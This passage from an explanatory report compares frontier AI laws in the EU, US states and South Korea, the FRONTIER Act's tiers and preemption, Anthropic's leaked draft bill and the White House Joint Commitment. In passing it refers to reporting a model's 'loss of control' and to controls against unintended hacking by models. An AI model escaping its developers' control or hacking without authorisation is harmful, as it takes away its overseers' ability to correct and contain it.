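| Compute threshold | Treat every general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP as covered | Compute totals, because each law counts differently; the notice to the European Commission |
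| Risks | Assess the EU's list and the fundamental rights that South Korea protects | Californian summaries, which need cover only catastrophic risk |
| Incidents | Start the clock at a reasonable belief and be ready to send a first notice within 24 hours | Definitions, forms and recipients |
| Outside checks | Give evaluators and auditors the same set of records | The EU Code's evaluators test the model; the Illinois auditor checks compliance |
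| Publication | Write one full report and derive shorter versions from it | What the public, the AI Office and South Korea's minister each receive |

Following the strictest rule everywhere creates some unnecessary work. A developer with ten models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP might sell only two of them in Europe. If it assessed all ten under the Code, it would do eight assessments that no frontier law required.

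Publication needs the most care. The laboratory's EU Model Report must include random samples of test inputs and outputs, some of which might help an attacker, so the laboratory would leave them out of anything it published in California. But the public version must agree with the confidential one. If the laboratory told the AI Office that it seriously doubted its safeguards and told Californians that the risk was low, the public statement could be illegally misleading.

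South Korea is the hardest jurisdiction to plan for, because its notice is apparently still a draft. The laboratory can reuse its tests and records there, but it can't yet know the final deadlines or what evidence the ministry will accept.

### Patchwork or national standard?

Opponents of Illinois's AI bills repeatedly argued in the spring of 2026 that laws varying from state to state stifle innovation, according to the local news report *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (Beecher Local, 2026). President Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 to prevent such variation. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws and urged Congress to pass a uniform federal law. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court to block it.

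The complaint is currently weak for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have established a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate both in those states and nationwide. Crowell & Moring take a similar view. The invented laboratory could use the same framework and transparency report in all three states. It would file 12 quarterly summaries a year instead of four, but could send much the same text to each state. Davis Wright Tremaine still advises developers to plan separately for the different agencies, audits and whistleblower rules.

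The complaint is more persuasive as a prediction. A Michigan bill would use different thresholds, and the proposed second version of New York's law would require state-licensed auditors. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the state Senate in 2026 after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he has since unseated a sitting senator and is about to join that chamber. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about preemption in early December.

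CSIS suggests that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal law that overrides (pre-empts) them and reduces the compliance burden. If that law covered only frontier safety, it would leave in place state rules on chatbots and automated decisions, which affect far more companies.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support pre-empting state laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a first draft in June 2026 would have pre-empted those laws for three years.

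The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. In September, the legislative tracker entry *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) listed no further step, and there is no sign of a vote since. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House bill *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines three cumulative tiers. Revenue and spending figures include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

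| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; registration and fees; summaries of internal-use risks |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

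The bill's printed text gives the compute threshold as "10✖26", which is 260 if read literally. This must be a misprint, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives 10^26.

The spending test would close a gap in the state laws. The hypothetical start-up, with $1.5 billion in yearly research spending but only $40 million in revenue last year, would not have to publish a framework in any of the three states. Under the federal bill, it would be a large developer if it had earned slightly more than $10 million in the two years before that. The laboratory would be in the top tier. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the bill as a single national standard that applies to a handful of companies and spares smaller innovators.

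Several of the bill's duties are stricter than those in state law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have had to be reported, although the bill does not define loss of control. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, so a large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

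The outside assessments would also go further than the Illinois audit. At least every six months, a licensed organisation would have to judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate, not just whether the developer followed its own framework. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is weaker than a fixed limit on risk, because a sufficiently useful model could pass with a considerable chance of disaster.

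The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could lead to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on those grounds. LawAI considers this kind of limit important because ad hoc action under older powers may give a company no due process.

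### How far the bill would override state law

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. It appears to cover existing laws, since it bars enforcement as well as adoption, and the sponsors' summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. A state might still argue that duties already in force are not new.

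States could still regulate how companies use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws that don't target AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on general consumer and nuisance law. State whistleblower protections might also survive, since the bill's list of pre-empted subjects doesn't include them.

The override protects any company that builds an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to developers with a model above 10^26 operations. A company whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations would not need a safety framework under federal law, and no state could require one. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This gap is a serious weakness because, according to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations.

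The override also has no delayed start, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law. The federal government would then have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish frameworks. Unless Congress added a transition, companies could drop their state duties months before the federal ones began. Unlike the June draft's override, this one would not expire.

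### Anthropic's leaked draft and Amodei's principles

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would require third-party evaluators to assess frontier developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, a commentary for the news site Transformer, Hashim (2026) considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

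The department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

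The case for involving a court is reasonable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not normally challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, and an administration could use provisional orders against a company it disliked. Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's experience of being targeted by a "capricious executive branch". But a court could review an order soon after it took effect, which would protect the company without leaving the model available during a long court case.

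Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override the three state frontier laws. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

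Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed broader principles for legislation on frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They would also let the government block risky training and would limit how fast AI can improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses each principle.

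The effect of Amodei's proposals on state law would depend on the bill that Congress wrote. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the proposals are a step in the right direction but do not go far enough. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

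### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. In the four-point plan described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to prevent unintended hacking, outside assessments, and an independent board committee to review progress.

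*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce them. President Trump called them "morally binding" and continued to oppose legislation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this kind of self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered. The Dumfries House Principles are another voluntary pledge.

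The Joint Commitment does not affect state law. But if a signatory wrote the commitment's promises into its Californian framework, state law would require it to keep them.

| Proposal | Who it covers | Would it override state frontier laws? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Yes, with no expiry date | In House committees, as far as is known |
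| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Yes, and it would also limit state courts | Leaked; under revision |
| Amodei's principles | Frontier laboratories | Not by themselves | Essay |
| Joint Commitment | Six signatories | No | Signed; voluntary |

### What a single federal rule would gain and lose

The FRONTIER Act would give the laboratory one American regulator and one incident form instead of three of each, and one register instead of the two in New York and Illinois. The laboratory's duties in the EU and South Korea would stay the same. The immediate saving would be modest because the states already share a template, but it would grow if states such as Michigan and Utah passed their own laws.

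In return, states would lose the power to set stronger rules. Illinois made audits compulsory nine months after California passed its law without them. If Congress had overridden state laws in 2025, Illinois could not have done this. The FRONTIER Act would partly make up for this loss by letting the Under Secretary update the rules for frameworks. Under Anthropic's draft, stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

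Enforcement could also suffer if the administration disliked the law. State attorneys general could sign up to receive reports and sue for the federal penalties, but they could not sue over violations that the US Attorney General was already pursuing. A federal suit would also put an earlier state suit on hold, so a weak federal case could delay a stronger state one.

Congress could instead set a federal minimum and let states add to it, which would protect stronger state duties but allow the patchwork of state laws to grow. The June draft's three-year limit on the override was a compromise, since Congress would then have had to renew the override or let the states act again. As written, the FRONTIER Act requires more of most covered developers than any of the three state laws does, so replacing those laws with it would probably raise the standard at first. The result would be much worse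 if Congress weakened the Act's duties during negotiations and kept the permanent override.
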